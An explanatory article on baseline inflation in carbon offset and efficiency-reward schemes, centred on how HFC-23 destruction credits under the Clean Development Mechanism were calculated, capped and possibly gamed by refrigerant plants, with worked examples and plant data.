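# Baseline inflation in carbon offset and efficiency-reward schemes

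## How payment for reductions against a baseline works

Some environmental schemes pay people and firms to emit or consume less than they otherwise would have. For example, a chemical plant can burn off a waste gas and sell certificates for the tonnes it kept out of the air. A landowner can earn money by leaving a forest standing, and an electricity customer by switching off the air conditioning on a hot afternoon. Each scheme needs a baseline, which is an estimate of what emissions or consumption would have been without the payment, and the people it pays often have some influence over that estimate. Baseline inflation means raising the baseline above its true value, so that the scheme pays for reductions that didn't happen.

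### Baselines, credits and the Clean Development Mechanism

The business-as-usual level is the level of emissions or consumption that would have occurred without the scheme. Nobody can observe this level once a participant has joined, so administrators estimate it. This estimate is the baseline, and administrators pay for the difference between it and the level they measure. Aldy and Halem (2024) give the example of a new wind farm. If its developer can show that a coal-fired power station would otherwise have been built, the carbon dioxide that station would have emitted is the baseline, and the wind farm earns credit for avoiding it.

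A carbon credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent that the seller claims to have avoided or removed. Under the rules of the United Nations climate convention (UNFCCC), other greenhouse gases convert into carbon dioxide equivalent by their global warming potential, the warming a tonne of the gas causes relative to a tonne of carbon dioxide. The buyer, typically a government or firm with a limit on its own emissions, uses the credit instead of cutting a tonne itself. The buyer therefore emits one tonne more, which leaves total emissions unchanged if the seller really avoided or removed a tonne and raises them by a tonne if it did not.

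Administrators set many baselines from historical data. The base period is the time those data cover. The crediting period is the time, usually later and longer, during which reductions earn payment.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited the emissions of industrialised countries, created the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) call it the largest carbon offset market in the world in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*. Developers of projects in developing countries joined voluntarily and sold their credits to buyers in countries with emission limits. Under UNFCCC's *Decision 15/CP.7*, the developer proposed a baseline using an approved method, an auditor under contract to the developer checked it, and an executive board registered the project. Crediting ran for up to ten years, or for seven years with two possible renewals. By 19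 November 2025 the CDM had 7,830 registered projects and had issued more than 2,457 million credits, according to UNFCCC (2025). Governments decided that month to close it. Developers could request new credits until 30 June 2026, and transactions in the CDM's registry stop on 31 December 2026.

### When inflating the baseline pays

For each year of the crediting period, the participant receives

payment = price × (baseline − measured level).

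The CDM calculated credits this way, with a correction for leakage, the emissions a project causes outside its own boundary. *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism* (Muthirayan, Baeyens and colleagues, 2019) gives the same formula for demand response, which pays electricity customers to use less when supply is short. The payment is the baseline minus the metered use, multiplied by a reward per kilowatt-hour.

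The scheme pays a set price for each tonne by which measured emissions fall below the baseline, so raising the baseline by a tonne increases the payment as much as cutting emissions by a tonne. But the participant has to keep emissions down in every year of the crediting period, whereas a higher baseline, once the administrator has accepted it, increases the payment every year without further effort.

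Suppose a participant spends an amount *C* on pushing up its emissions during the base period, and the baseline rises by Δ*B* as a result. Over a crediting period of *T* years the extra payment is *p* × *T* × Δ*B*. Inflation pays when

*p* × *T* × Δ*B* > *C*.

The cost *C* covers wasted material and fuel, wear on equipment, and the expected penalty if someone finds out. A careful participant would also discount payments that arrive years later. The condition does not include the measured level *m*, so as long as the baseline stays above *m*, a participant who makes deep, real cuts gains as much from inflation as one who makes none.

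A hypothetical factory emits 100 tonnes a year and would continue to do so without the scheme. Credits sell for $10 a tonne, the crediting period lasts seven years, and the baseline equals emissions in a single base year. The factory can cut its emissions to 60 tonnes a year. If it operates normally in the base year, it earns $10 × (100 − 60) = $400 a year, or $2,800 in all. If the manager instead runs the process carelessly that year, the factory emits 130 tonnes and wastes $500 of raw material. The baseline becomes 130 tonnes, and the factory earns $10 × (130 − 60) = $700 a year, or $4,900 in all. The $500 of wasted material brings in an extra $2,100. Of the 490 credits the factory sells, 210 are manufactured savings, reductions that exist only because of the inflated baseline. The factory also emitted 30 real extra tonnes in the base year.

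The result depends heavily on how the administrator turns base-period records into a baseline. If the baseline is an average over several years and the manager inflates only one of them, the 30 tonnes spread out:

| Baseline | Crediting period | Rise in baseline | Extra payment | Gain after the $500 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One base year | 7 years | 30 tonnes | $2,100 | $1,600 |
| Average of three base years | 7 years | 10 tonnes | $700 | $200 |
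| Average of five base years | 7 years | 6 tonnes | $420 | −$80 |
| One base year | 1 year | 30 tonnes | $300 | −$200 |

When the baseline is an average over *n* base years, each tonne added to the base-period total earns *p* × *T*/*n*, where *p* is the payment per tonne and *T* is the number of crediting years. At a given price, the gain therefore depends on the ratio of crediting years to base years. If the administrator had used the highest base year instead of the average, one year of high emissions would have been enough to set the baseline, however long the base period was.

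### Three ways a baseline can exceed business as usual

In the factory example the participant really emitted more. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people change their behaviour because somebody else will bear the cost. *The Economics of Carbon Offsets* (Bushnell, 2012) describes two forms. A firm or country can invest in polluting plant to collect payment for dropping the investment later, or it can delay an improvement it was going to make anyway until somebody pays for it. Delay is harder to detect because it keeps emissions from falling rather than raising them.

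An administrator can know that a plant was built only to earn credits and still have reason to issue them. Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, illustrates this with a small game. A developer can build a plant that is worth building only if it earns credits for running a device that removes most of its emissions. Even with the device, the plant would emit more than whatever the developer would have done instead. The CDM's executive board knows all this and would prefer that the plant not be built, but the developer moves first. Once the plant is running, the board can issue credits and get most of the emissions removed, or withhold them and the developer will leave the device off. The board does better by issuing credits, and the developer builds the plant because it foresees this. Calel argues that repeating the game does not change the outcome, because a developer who always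 builds gets the best available payoff in every round.

The game does assume that the board decides case by case. A rule excluding such plants in advance would remove that choice. The CDM had such a rule for makers of HCFC-22, a refrigerant whose production creates the greenhouse gas HFC-23 as a by-product. Munnings and colleagues note that the CDM's methods effectively excluded new plants.

A baseline can also rise without any change in behaviour if whoever draws up the estimate picks a favourable one. Liu and Cui (2017), in *Baseline manipulation in voluntary carbon offset programs*, point out that economic models usually have the regulator setting the baseline, while in practice the better-informed developers are likely to define it themselves. The CDM let developers choose among historical emissions, the emissions of an economically attractive technology, and the average emissions of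 recent similar projects in the best-performing fifth of their category. They could also include a scenario in which emissions would have risen. UNFCCC rules did require them to justify their choice and use "transparent and conservative" assumptions. Inflating the estimate this way takes mostly paperwork, so *C* in the condition above can be very small.

Adverse selection can occur without anyone doing anything wrong. The administrator's estimates are too high for some candidates and too low for others, and the first group has more reason to join. Muthirayan and colleagues mention the electricity customer who happens to be on holiday when the operator calls for reductions and is paid even though the house would have been empty anyway. Kala Krishna, in a comment printed with Bushnell's chapter, cites the US House of Representatives, which set out in 2007 to make its offices carbon neutral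 and spent $14,500 paying farmers not to plough, although they had already stopped. *Additionality of Carbon Offsets* attributes the difficulty to unequal information. Business as usual is what the developer would have emitted without income from credits, and judging that requires knowing how much the project earns by itself, which only the developer knows.

Moral hazard and the favourable estimate are forms of baseline inflation because somebody raises the baseline in both, whereas adverse selection only resembles it. All three produce a baseline above what the participant would have emitted, so an investigator needs more than a scheme's accounts to tell them apart. Bushnell suggests comparing firms that become eligible for credits with firms that do not, ideally after choosing between applicants at random. An unusual rise in emissions among the eligible firms suggests inflation. A favourable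 estimate would show up in the project documents as a method or assumption that is hard to defend on other grounds. Looking only at participants can be misleading, because a plant that happened to have an exceptionally busy base year has a generous baseline and therefore a good reason to join. Its records show the same rise and fall as those of a plant that inflated its baseline on purpose.

Bushnell distinguishes adverse selection from a case in which the regulator overestimates emissions overall. Suppose the regulator expects two plants to emit 100 tonnes each. If one would really emit 80 and the other 120, only the first joins. It sells 20 credits without reducing its emissions. The pair still emits the 200 tonnes the regulator planned for, and the buyers emit 20 more, for a total of 220. If instead both plants would emit 80, both join and sell 40 credits between them without reducing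 their emissions. The pair emits 160 tonnes and the buyers use the credits to emit another 40, so the total is the planned 200. The scheme still raises emissions compared with having no scheme. Whether the distinction matters depends on how strict the original limits were, and Bushnell regards the Kyoto limits as too lax for it to count for much. He treats deliberate inflation as having no redeeming feature of this kind.

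### Over-crediting and under-crediting

A baseline can also be too low, and a scheme's effect on emissions depends on both errors. Munnings and colleagues illustrate this with a graph of annual emissions in tonnes. Business-as-usual emissions rise each year, while the baseline is flat. The project cuts its emissions to zero, so it earns credits for everything under the baseline. In the early years, the baseline is above business as usual, and the area between the lines is over-crediting, meaning credits for reductions that did not happen. In the later years, business as usual is above the baseline, and the area between the lines is under-crediting, meaning real reductions that earn no credits. The area under both lines represents credits that match real reductions. If buyers use all the credits, the net effect on emissions during the crediting period is the over-credited area minus the under-credited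 area.

Take a business-as-usual level of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 tonnes over five years (these numbers are invented too).

| Case | Over-credited | Under-credited | Net change in emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of 100 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Participant inflates the baseline to 110 | 60 | 10 | +50 |
| Baseline of 100, but the participant who joins would have emitted 10 less each year | 60 | 10 | +50 |
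| Cautious baseline of 90 | 10 | 60 | −50 |

Inflation raises the baseline and adverse selection lowers the business-as-usual line, but the damage here is the same. The graph doesn't show the extra emissions during the base period, which only moral hazard causes.

Under-crediting gives participants less reason to join a scheme. In the fifth year of the first case, the participant must cut 20 tonnes before earning any credits. At $10 a credit, cutting all 120 tonnes earns $1,000, which is worth doing only if the cuts cost less than about $8.30 a tonne. Projects with very cheap reductions, which included HFC-23 destruction, will accept that. Munnings and colleagues caution that other kinds of project might stay out.

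A strict baseline protects the atmosphere but reduces participation. Bento, Kanbur and Leard (2016), in *On the Importance of Baseline Setting in Carbon Offsets Markets*, are fairly hopeful that a regulator can adjust the baseline so that credits match real reductions on average, without losing most of the cost savings. Millard-Ball (2013) is less hopeful in *The Trouble With Voluntary Emissions Trading*. He simulated credits for the whole transport sector of developing countries, where business-as-usual emissions are very uncertain, and found that a baseline generous enough to attract many countries increases payments and environmental damage so much that the scheme looks extremely unattractive. *Bigger is Better*, on payments for avoided deforestation, adds that a pure subsidy gets everyone to take part but requires large transfers.

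### Charging for every unit instead

A tax on each tonne needs no baseline. The firm pays *p* × *m*, and the authority only has to measure *m*. Cap-and-trade, in which firms must hold a permit for every tonne they emit, works the same way, and Bushnell describes its baseline as "essentially zero". Krishna points out that governments can track emission levels more easily than changes in them, because measuring a change also requires checking past levels and gives people a reason to tamper with them.

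The payment *p* × (*B* − *m*) equals *pB* − *pm*, which is a charge of *p* on every tonne plus a gift of *pB*. During the crediting period, an extra tonne therefore costs the participant *p*, just as it would under a tax. But the gift can create bad incentives. If its size depends on past emissions, an extra tonne in the base period earns money, where a tax in force at the time would have made it cost money. The gift can also make a plant worth building or keeping open when it otherwise would not be, as in Calel's game, while a tax makes the plant less worthwhile.

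Schemes pay for reductions because charging for emissions is often not feasible. Bushnell's first reason is that a tonne emitted anywhere warms the whole planet, but no authority can tax emissions everywhere. Some sources, such as land use, are too scattered to bring under permits at reasonable cost, and some industries have enough political influence to avoid a charge. Paying for reductions can also save money. In Bushnell's illustration, cutting a tonne costs €20 in the European carbon market and €2 through preventing deforestation in Africa. A European firm that pays for the African reduction achieves the same result for €18 less, provided that reduction is real.

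An electricity operator could charge customers a price that rises whenever power is scarce, and Muthirayan and colleagues acknowledge that this is ideally the efficient solution. But it requires more elaborate metering and communications, and customers may not respond to it, so the operator instead pays them to use less than a baseline.

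## How HFC-23 credits were calculated and what they were worth

By mid-2010, 52 percent of all CDM credits had come from destroying HFC-23, according to *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"* by the CDM Meth Panel, the group of experts that advises the CDM's executive board on calculation methods. UNFCCC's *Implications of the establishment of new hydrochlorofluorocarbon-22 (HCFC-22) facilities* (2011) counts 19 registered projects, 11 of them in China and 5 in India, which together had 277 million credits by April 2011.

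### How the gas forms and how plants destroy it

HCFC-22 is a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics such as PTFE, the coating on non-stick pans. A plant makes it by reacting chloroform with hydrogen fluoride, using an antimony compound as a catalyst. Fluorine usually replaces two of the three chlorine atoms in each chloroform molecule, but in a few molecules it replaces all three, producing HFC-23. The plant then condenses the HCFC-22 into a liquid, while the HFC-23 remains a vapour and leaves through a vent (Schneider, Graichen and Matz, 2005, *Implications of the CDM on other Conventions*).

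HFC-23 is not toxic and has almost no commercial use, and developing countries typically let plants release it. The Kyoto Protocol's accounting rules treated one tonne of HFC-23 as having the same warming effect as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so destroying a tonne earned 11,700 credits.

The waste ratio, *w*, is the number of tonnes of HFC-23 formed per tonne of HCFC-22 produced. UNFCCC cites a range of 1.4 to 4 percent from the scientific literature, while CDM plants reported values between 0.9 and 5.4 percent. Operators have some control over the ratio, which depends on how hard the plant is running, the type and age of the catalyst, and other operating conditions. Some American plants cut theirs from 3 or 4 percent to between 1.5 and 2 percent. The chemical company DuPont told the CDM's board that its Louisville plant had reached 1.37 percent and that this made economic sense. A lower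 ratio wastes less fluorine, but Schneider and colleagues caution that the cheapest way to run a plant is not necessarily the way that produces the least HFC-23.

No adjustment brings the ratio to zero, so plants need to destroy the rest, usually in an incinerator. The project at Ulsan in South Korea was the model for the CDM's rules. Its operator planned to heat the gas to more than 1,200°C with air, steam and natural gas. This breaks the gas down into carbon dioxide and two acids, which the plant dissolves in water and neutralises with lime. A few plants use an electric plasma arc instead. Both methods destroy more than 99.9 percent of the gas. The process, its fuel and its waste disposal add three or four tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per tonne of HFC-23, which is negligible next to the 11,700 tonnes for the gas itself.

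### Credits worth more than the product

A plant that makes 1 kg of HCFC-22 at a waste ratio of 3 percent also makes 0.03 kg of HFC-23. Multiplying that by HFC-23's global warming potential of 11,700 gives 351 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent, or 0.351 credits. At an assumed price of $10 a credit, burning the HFC-23 from 1 kg of HCFC-22 earns $3.51.

Schneider, Graichen and Stricker (2004), in *Submission to the CDM Executive Board on HFC-23 CDM projects*, assumed that the refrigerant, HCFC-22, cost $1.70 per kilogram to make. They estimated that incineration, including the equipment, cost $4 to $6 per kilogram of HFC-23, or 12 to 18 cents per kilogram of HCFC-22 if the plant produced 3 percent as much HFC-23 as HCFC-22. On these figures, the credits would cover both costs and leave the operator at least $1.63 per kilogram of HCFC-22 before it sold any refrigerant.

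The UN climate secretariat reached a similar result. UNFCCC's *Issues arising from the implementation of potential project activities* (2005) uses a ratio of HFC-23 to HCFC-22 of 2.9 percent. It gives net credit income per kilogram of HCFC-22 as $1.50 at $5 a credit and about $3.17 at $10. HCFC-22 itself sold for $1 to $2 per kilogram.

UNFCCC's 2011 paper puts the investment in an incinerator at $2 million to $8 million, while Munnings and colleagues cite about $13.6 million. At $10 a credit, a plant making 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year at a 3 percent ratio would earn $35.1 million a year, enough to pay off even the more expensive incinerator in under five months.

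The price of credits and the share the operator keeps matter much more. Schneider and colleagues calculated three cases in their 2005 paper. With a 1.5 percent ratio, $5 credits and half the credits going to other parties, the net income was $0.30 per kilogram of HCFC-22, or 11 percent of the production cost. With a 2.2 percent ratio, $10 credits and the operator keeping three quarters of them, the net income slightly exceeded the production cost. With a 3 percent ratio, $15 credits and the operator keeping nearly all of them, it was more than four times the production cost.

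### The first rule and the warnings about it

The board approved a calculation method for these projects, AM0001, in July 2003. Leaving out small corrections for the incinerator's own emissions and for leakage, it is

credits = (HFC-23 destroyed − HFC-23 the law requires the plant to destroy) × 11,700.

The second term was usually zero because most host countries had no such law. The first term was based on the waste gas the plant made in the current year, whereas the baseline for the factory in the previous section came from records of past emissions. The method assumed that the plant would otherwise have released all of this gas, so an operator could raise the baseline during the crediting period by making more waste gas and burning it.

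The board foresaw this and limited the quantity that could earn credits. The CDM Meth Panel's *Draft Approved baseline methodology AM0001* sets the limit at the year's actual HCFC-22 production multiplied by a fixed waste ratio. The ratio is the plant's lowest annual value from the three years before it began destroying HFC-23, capped at 4 percent. Versions 1 and 2 of AM0001 used this rule.

Under this rule, an operator could earn more by making more HCFC-22, but not by letting the ratio rise above its fixed value. Each extra tonne cost about $1,700 to produce and, at a ratio of 4 percent, earned 468 credits, worth $4,680 at $10 each. The base period also depended on when the project started, so an operator who began incineration in the second half of 2006 or later could have used three base years that all came after the board approved the method.

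New plants without historical data could use the lowest default ratio in the guidelines of the IPCC, the UN's panel of climate scientists. Schneider, Graichen and Stricker pointed out that the guidelines contained only one default, 4 percent, which was close to the worst ratio found in practice.

The three worked at the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, and sent their paper to the board on 7 October 2004. The board had suspended AM0001 the month before and asked for comments, after the first two projects, at Ulsan and in the Indian state of Gujarat, had applied for registration. Their calculation, at a 4 percent ratio, showed how far credits could reduce the cost of making HCFC-22:

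| Credit price | Incineration cost per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent | Net credit income per kg of HCFC-22 | Production cost after credit income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $0.80 | $1.03 | $0.67 |
| $5 | $0.50 | $2.11 | −$0.41 |
| $10 | $0.30 | $4.54 | −$2.84 |

They warned that if credits sold for more than about $4, it would be profitable to build an HCFC-22 plant only to burn its waste, without selling any refrigerant. The same calculation with a 3 percent ratio gives a threshold of a little over $5. Even if nobody did this, credits would let plants in developing countries undercut those in industrialised countries. If production moved, the same emissions would be counted twice, because the country that lost the plant would report lower emissions while the new plant sold credits for burning its own HFC-23. Governments would also have a reason not to regulate the gas, since a law requiring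 its destruction would eliminate the credits. Schneider and colleagues estimated that these side effects would probably outweigh the reductions from incineration.

Several of the 22 submissions to the board disputed the claim that cheaper HCFC-22 would increase demand. They argued that the refrigerant accounted for less than 1 percent of the price of a new air conditioner or refrigerator, so even a large fall in its price would lead to few additional sales. This objection is reasonable, but it does not address the concern about production for credits alone, because an operator could vent the refrigerant instead of selling it and still profit from the credits.

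The Öko-Institut preferred removing HFC-23 from the CDM and having an international fund pay for incinerators directly. Its second choice was to admit only existing plants, lower the ceiling on the waste ratio to 2 percent and deduct 30 percent of the credits to allow for side effects. The CDM Executive Board did not adopt the deduction, but in December 2004 it restricted AM0001 to existing plants and set the ceiling at 3 percent, according to its *Executive Board of the Clean Development Mechanism Seventeenth Meeting Report* (2004).

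The new rules came too late for the two projects that had prompted the debate. The CDM Executive Board registered both in February 2005, while the revised text was still unfinished, according to its *Executive Board of the Clean Development Mechanism Eighteenth Meeting Report* (2005). Munnings and colleagues count two projects under versions 1 and 2 and expected them to account for about 5 percent of HFC-23 emissions from participating plants.

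### Why new plants could not take part

Under the final wording, an existing plant was one that had operated for at least three years between the start of 2000 and the end of 2004 and had stayed in operation until its project began. In December 2005 the Kyoto Protocol's member governments endorsed the reason for restricting credits to existing plants, which was that credits for new plants could cause the world to produce more HCFC-22 or HFC-23 than it otherwise would, and the CDM should not have that effect. Munnings and colleagues say the restriction makes the popular belief that the CDM rewarded building new plants wrong.

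The restriction did nothing about HFC-23 from the plants it excluded. Governments encouraged industrialised countries and development banks to find other ways to pay for its destruction, and asked a technical body to keep working on the problem (UNFCCC, 2005). Talks over the following years produced no agreement. One proposal would have given the credits to a government or international institution, which would have reimbursed the operator's costs, removing most of the reason to produce extra waste. Production data and atmospheric measurements suggested that new plants had continued to release substantial amounts of HFC-23 in 2007 and 2008 (UNFCCC, 2011).

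The Meth Panel found that the restriction also gave owners a strong incentive to run existing plants beyond their normal lifetime. A replacement would have earned no credits for burning its waste, even if it produced less waste per tonne of product.

### The two caps in versions 3 to 5

From version 3 onwards, a plant's production in the base period limited its credits. For any year, let *P* be the plant's HCFC-22 production and *w* its waste ratio. Let *P*₀ and *w*₀ be the caps on each, which the project documents fixed in advance. The CDM Executive Board's *Guidance on accounting eligible HFC-23*, from May 2008, gives the creditable tonnes of HFC-23 as

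min(*P* × *w*, *P* × *w*₀, *P*₀ × *w*₀, *P*₀ × *w*).

- *P* × *w* is the HFC-23 that the plant really made that year. The operator had to subtract anything it sold, used or released.
- *P* × *w*₀ is what the plant would have made at the capped ratio. It prevents the operator from earning more by raising the ratio.
- *P*₀ × *w*₀ is the limit for a plant at both caps, and no plant could earn more in a year, apart from credits for eligible gas in storage from the year before.
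- *P*₀ × *w* applies the current ratio to capped production. It matters when a plant produces more HCFC-22 than its cap allows but at a lower ratio.

Versions 1 and 2 used only the first two terms. Version 5 contains the first three, and the fourth appears in the 2008 guidance. The board wrote that guidance because operators had been requesting credits for periods shorter than a year, and some had counted stored HFC-23 as already destroyed. The four terms reduce to the lower of *P* and *P*₀, multiplied by the lower of *w* and *w*₀.

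The CDM Executive Board's *Revision to the approved baseline and monitoring methodology AM0001* explains how version 5 set the caps. *P*₀ was the plant's highest annual production in its last three years of operation between 2000 and 2004. Some plants could switch between HCFC-22 and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), an older family of refrigerants, and could add the HCFC-22 equivalent of their CFC output to the total. A plant that had made 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 could add up to about 715 tonnes. Carbon Market Watch's *Additional information REV0186* (2010) calls the cap "relatively generous" because it combined the highest year with this allowance.

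*w*₀ was the lowest annual waste ratio from the three most recent years up to 2004, capped at 3 percent. A plant that lacked the data to estimate its ratio had to use 1.5 percent. The twelve plants that Munnings and colleagues studied averaged 3.2 percent in 2002, so the cap must have set some of their baselines below their actual ratios.

Of the two caps, *P*₀ was easier for an operator to inflate. AM0001 had been public since July 2003, which left operators about a year and a half of the base period to respond. One high year was enough to raise *P*₀, but raising *w*₀ required a high ratio in all three years, and 2002 was already over.

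Suppose an operator made an extra 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 in 2004 and raised its highest annual output by that amount. At a 3 percent ratio, the higher cap would have allowed 351,000 more credits a year, or about 2.46 million over a seven-year crediting period, provided the plant produced up to the cap. At $10 each, those credits would have been worth $24.6 million. If the operator could sell none of the extra refrigerant in 2004 or in the seven crediting years, it would have spent $13.6 million making it and up to about $1.3 million on incineration, and still come out nearly $10 million ahead.

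The production cap also left a reward for every tonne below it. If a plant would have made 8,000 tonnes without the scheme and its cap was 10,000, credits paid it to make the other 2,000. The Meth Panel thought it possible that some plants were doing this, and that they were taking business from newer plants outside the CDM with lower waste ratios. (The next section examines what the plants did.)

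### What an operator lost by improving the ratio

The table is for a plant with a production cap of 10,000 tonnes and a ratio cap of 3 percent. For comparison, it assumes the same fixed ratio under versions 1 and 2. It leaves out the small deduction for emissions from incineration.

| HCFC-22 produced (tonnes) | Waste ratio | HFC-23 made (tonnes) | Credits under versions 1–2 (millions) | Credits under versions 3–5 (millions) |
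|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3% | 300 | 3.510 | 3.510 |
| 10,000 | 4% | 400 | 3.510 | 3.510 |
| 12,000 | 3% | 360 | 4.212 | 3.510 |
| 12,000 | 2% | 240 | 2.808 | 2.340 |
| 8,000 | 4% | 320 | 2.808 | 2.808 |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 150 | 1.755 | 1.755 |

Raising the ratio from 3 to 4 percent earns no extra credits under either rule, and a plant with falling production cannot make up the loss with a higher ratio. In this respect the caps worked as the board intended. But an operator who cuts the ratio from 3 to 1.5 percent makes 150 tonnes less HFC-23 and forfeits 1.755 million credits a year, worth $17.55 million at $10 each. That is slightly more than the $17 million cost of making the plant's entire annual output of HCFC-22, at $1.70 a kilogram.

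The Meth Panel noted that plants also had an incentive to lower the ratio, since this reduces fluorine losses, but the saving is small. If all the raw material in those 150 tonnes had become HCFC-22 instead, the plant would have had about 185 more tonnes to sell, worth $370,000 at $2 a kilogram. It would also have saved at most $900,000 on incineration. At $10 each, the lost credits would have been worth more than ten times these two gains combined.

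The most profitable ratio was therefore the capped one, so a plant at 3 percent had a strong reason not to lower its ratio. If the plant would otherwise have improved its process, for example during a refurbishment, the baseline stayed above business as usual for as long as the operator delayed the improvement. Bushnell warned about this kind of delay. The Meth Panel acknowledged in its note that the cap did not account for improvements in technology, and suggested lowering it to the best ratio that existing technology could achieve. The board eventually reduced the cap to 1 percent in version 6.

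The penalty arose because AM0001 gave credits for burning HFC-23 but not for avoiding its formation. The board could have issued credits for production multiplied by the capped ratio, regardless of how much HFC-23 the plant made. An operator who halved the ratio would then have kept all its credits. This would have removed the reason to delay improvements, but it would have increased over-crediting, because a plant that was going to improve anyway would also have sold credits for the improvement.

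China's tax on revenue from HFC-23 credits reduced these incentives. According to Munnings and colleagues, the government imposed the 65 percent tax in 2005 because it expected very large profits. At a 3 percent ratio and $10 a credit, the operator kept $1.23 of the $3.51 per kilogram of HCFC-22. This was less than the $1.70 production cost, so making refrigerant just to throw it away was no longer profitable at that price. The loss from halving the ratio in the example fell from $17.55 million to about $6.1 million a year, still nearly five times the savings. Incineration also remained very profitable, since the operator kept $40,950 in credit revenue for each tonne of HFC-23 and paid $4,000 to $6,000 to destroy it. All the eligible plants joined despite the tax.

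## What the HFC-23 plants did once they could earn credits

An operator had two ways to sell reductions that weren't real. In the base years, 2000 to 2004, it could make more HCFC-22, or more waste per tonne of it, to obtain higher caps. Once it was earning credits, it could keep its waste ratio at the cap when it would otherwise have lowered it. There is strong evidence that some plants kept their ratios high. The evidence about the base years is weaker, because a booming market would have produced similar records.

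### Output in the base years

Seven CDM plants that published output figures for several base years increased their HCFC-22 production by about 50 percent between 2002 and 2004, while market analysts had predicted 33 percent growth for developing countries. Since a plant's highest annual output set its production cap, some of the difference could come from operators trying to raise their caps. Swing plants, which can switch between HCFC-22 and other gases such as CFCs, could have done this fairly easily.

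According to the CDM Executive Board's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)*, from November 2010, 14 of the 19 registered plants had their highest output in the last base year. If output had no trend, each of three base years would be equally likely to be the highest, and about six plants would have peaked in the last one. In a growing market, nearly all of them would have. The count therefore shows that most plants were growing, but not why.

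Demand for HCFC-22 is an obvious explanation. Carbon Market Watch's *REV0186* puts developing countries' total output at 117,000 tonnes in 2000 and 542,000 tonnes in 2008. The Panel also knew of plants that had converted from CFCs to HCFC-22 in these years. Conversion sharply raises a plant's recorded HCFC-22 output but raises its cap much less, because the rule already counted CFC production towards the cap. Such a plant can appear to have inflated its baseline even though it gained little. The Panel called the evidence inconclusive.

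Two Chinese plants, Changshu 3F Zhonghao (CDM project 306) and Jiangsu Meilan (CDM project 11), show how hard the records are to interpret. The World Bank had agreed to buy credits from both, and its *Analysis of HCFC-22 Production and Ratio of HFC-23 to HCFC-22* (2010) gives their annual output. The production cap was 30,979 tonnes at Changshu and 25,149 tonnes at Meilan, each equal to the plant's 2004 output.

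| Year | Plant 306, output as % of cap | Plant 306, output as % of capacity | Plant 11, output as % of cap | Plant 11, output as % of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 46 | 36 | 49 | 41 |
| 2003 | 65 | 50 | 71 | 59 |
| 2004 | 100 | 77 | 100 | 84 |
| 2005 | 121 | 93 | not available | not available |
| 2006 | 115 | 88 | not available | not available |
| 2007 | 125 | 97 | 135 | 113 |
| 2008 | 120 | 93 | 110 | 92 |
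| 2009 | 130 | 100 | 106 | 89 |

Both plants doubled their output in two years. This is less suspicious at plant 11, which had started both of its production units only in 2001 and was probably still working up to full production. Its output grew by 44 percent in 2003 and 41 percent in 2004, so growth did not speed up after the board approved AM0001 in July 2003. Growth at plant 306 rose from 39 percent to 55 percent over the same period.

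Plant 306 kept increasing its output after obtaining its cap, and both plants later made more HCFC-22 than their caps covered. A plant that had raised its output only to obtain a higher cap would probably have cut back instead. The tonnes above the cap earned no credits, so the operators must have thought the refrigerant worth making even without credits. These two plants would therefore probably have reached their caps without the CDM.

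The timing also makes it less likely that operators deliberately inflated the production cap. In February 2005, after the base period had ended, the board was still drafting the version of AM0001 that introduced this cap. An operator who increased output in 2004 to raise the cap would have been guessing at a future rule. Adding capacity was a more reliable way to earn credits, since the version then in force gave credits for the waste from all current output, up to the fixed ratio. An operator could have expanded for that reason and ended up with a higher cap by chance.

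Sales records would help separate these explanations. In August 2010 the board asked five Chinese plants for ten years of data, according to Inside Climate News' *World Bank Caught in Controversy Over Suspect Carbon Credits*. *Ethically Bankrupt* (2010), by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), says the board wanted monthly output and sales since 2000, and asked whether the plants had sold, stored or destroyed the HCFC-22 they made. It also says that any plant whose output had grown faster than the market had to explain why this was not baseline inflation. Even good answers would leave room for doubt about intent, because an operator can sell every tonne and still have chosen the timing with credits in mind.

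There is little sign that operators raised their waste ratios in the base years. The rule used the lowest of three annual ratios, so one wasteful year gained them nothing. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* gives these figures for three of the more efficient plants:

| Plant | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1105 (Changshu Haike, China) | 1.87% | 1.64% | 1.84% |
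| 232 (Shandong Dongyue, China) | 2.59% | 2.47% | 2.37% |
| 151 (Quimobásicos, Mexico) | 2.46% | 2.53% | 2.44% |

None of the three shows a clear rise. The average across all the plants was about 3 percent, the same as the ceiling in AM0001. This is weak evidence that operators were aiming for the ceiling, because the board had chosen 3 percent as a rough average for developing countries, and individual plants ranged from 1.64 to 5.44 percent.

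### Waste ratios just above the cap

Carbon Market Watch, then called CDM Watch, filed its document in March 2010 as a formal request to rewrite AM0001. It used records that the operators had submitted. The group took base-year waste ratios from the project documents of 18 of the 19 registered plants, since the remaining document did not give them. It also reviewed 163 monitoring reports, the periodic accounts of output and waste on which the CDM based its credits. By 10 February 2010, 17 of the 19 plants had received credits.

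The analysis compares the waste ratio in each monitoring report with the plant's ratio cap. An operator who ignored the credits would make HCFC-22 as cheaply as possible, and the ratio would drift as the catalyst aged and the load changed. An operator who wanted as many credits as possible would aim for a ratio slightly above the cap.

Carbon Market Watch found that most plants followed the second pattern:

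| Waste ratio while the plant could earn credits | Plants, by project number |
|---|---|
| At or slightly above the cap | 11, 193, 232, 306, 549, 550, 767, 807, 838, 868, 1194 |
| Below the cap in the first report, above it in all later ones | 449 |
| Sometimes above the cap and sometimes below | 1, 3, 115 |
| Above the cap, but well below it when no credits were available | 151, 1105 |

Most of these plants had varied much more between 2000 and 2004. The group argued persuasively that eleven of them were very unlikely to have settled just above their own caps by chance. A common technical limit would not explain the match either, because the caps differed from plant to plant.

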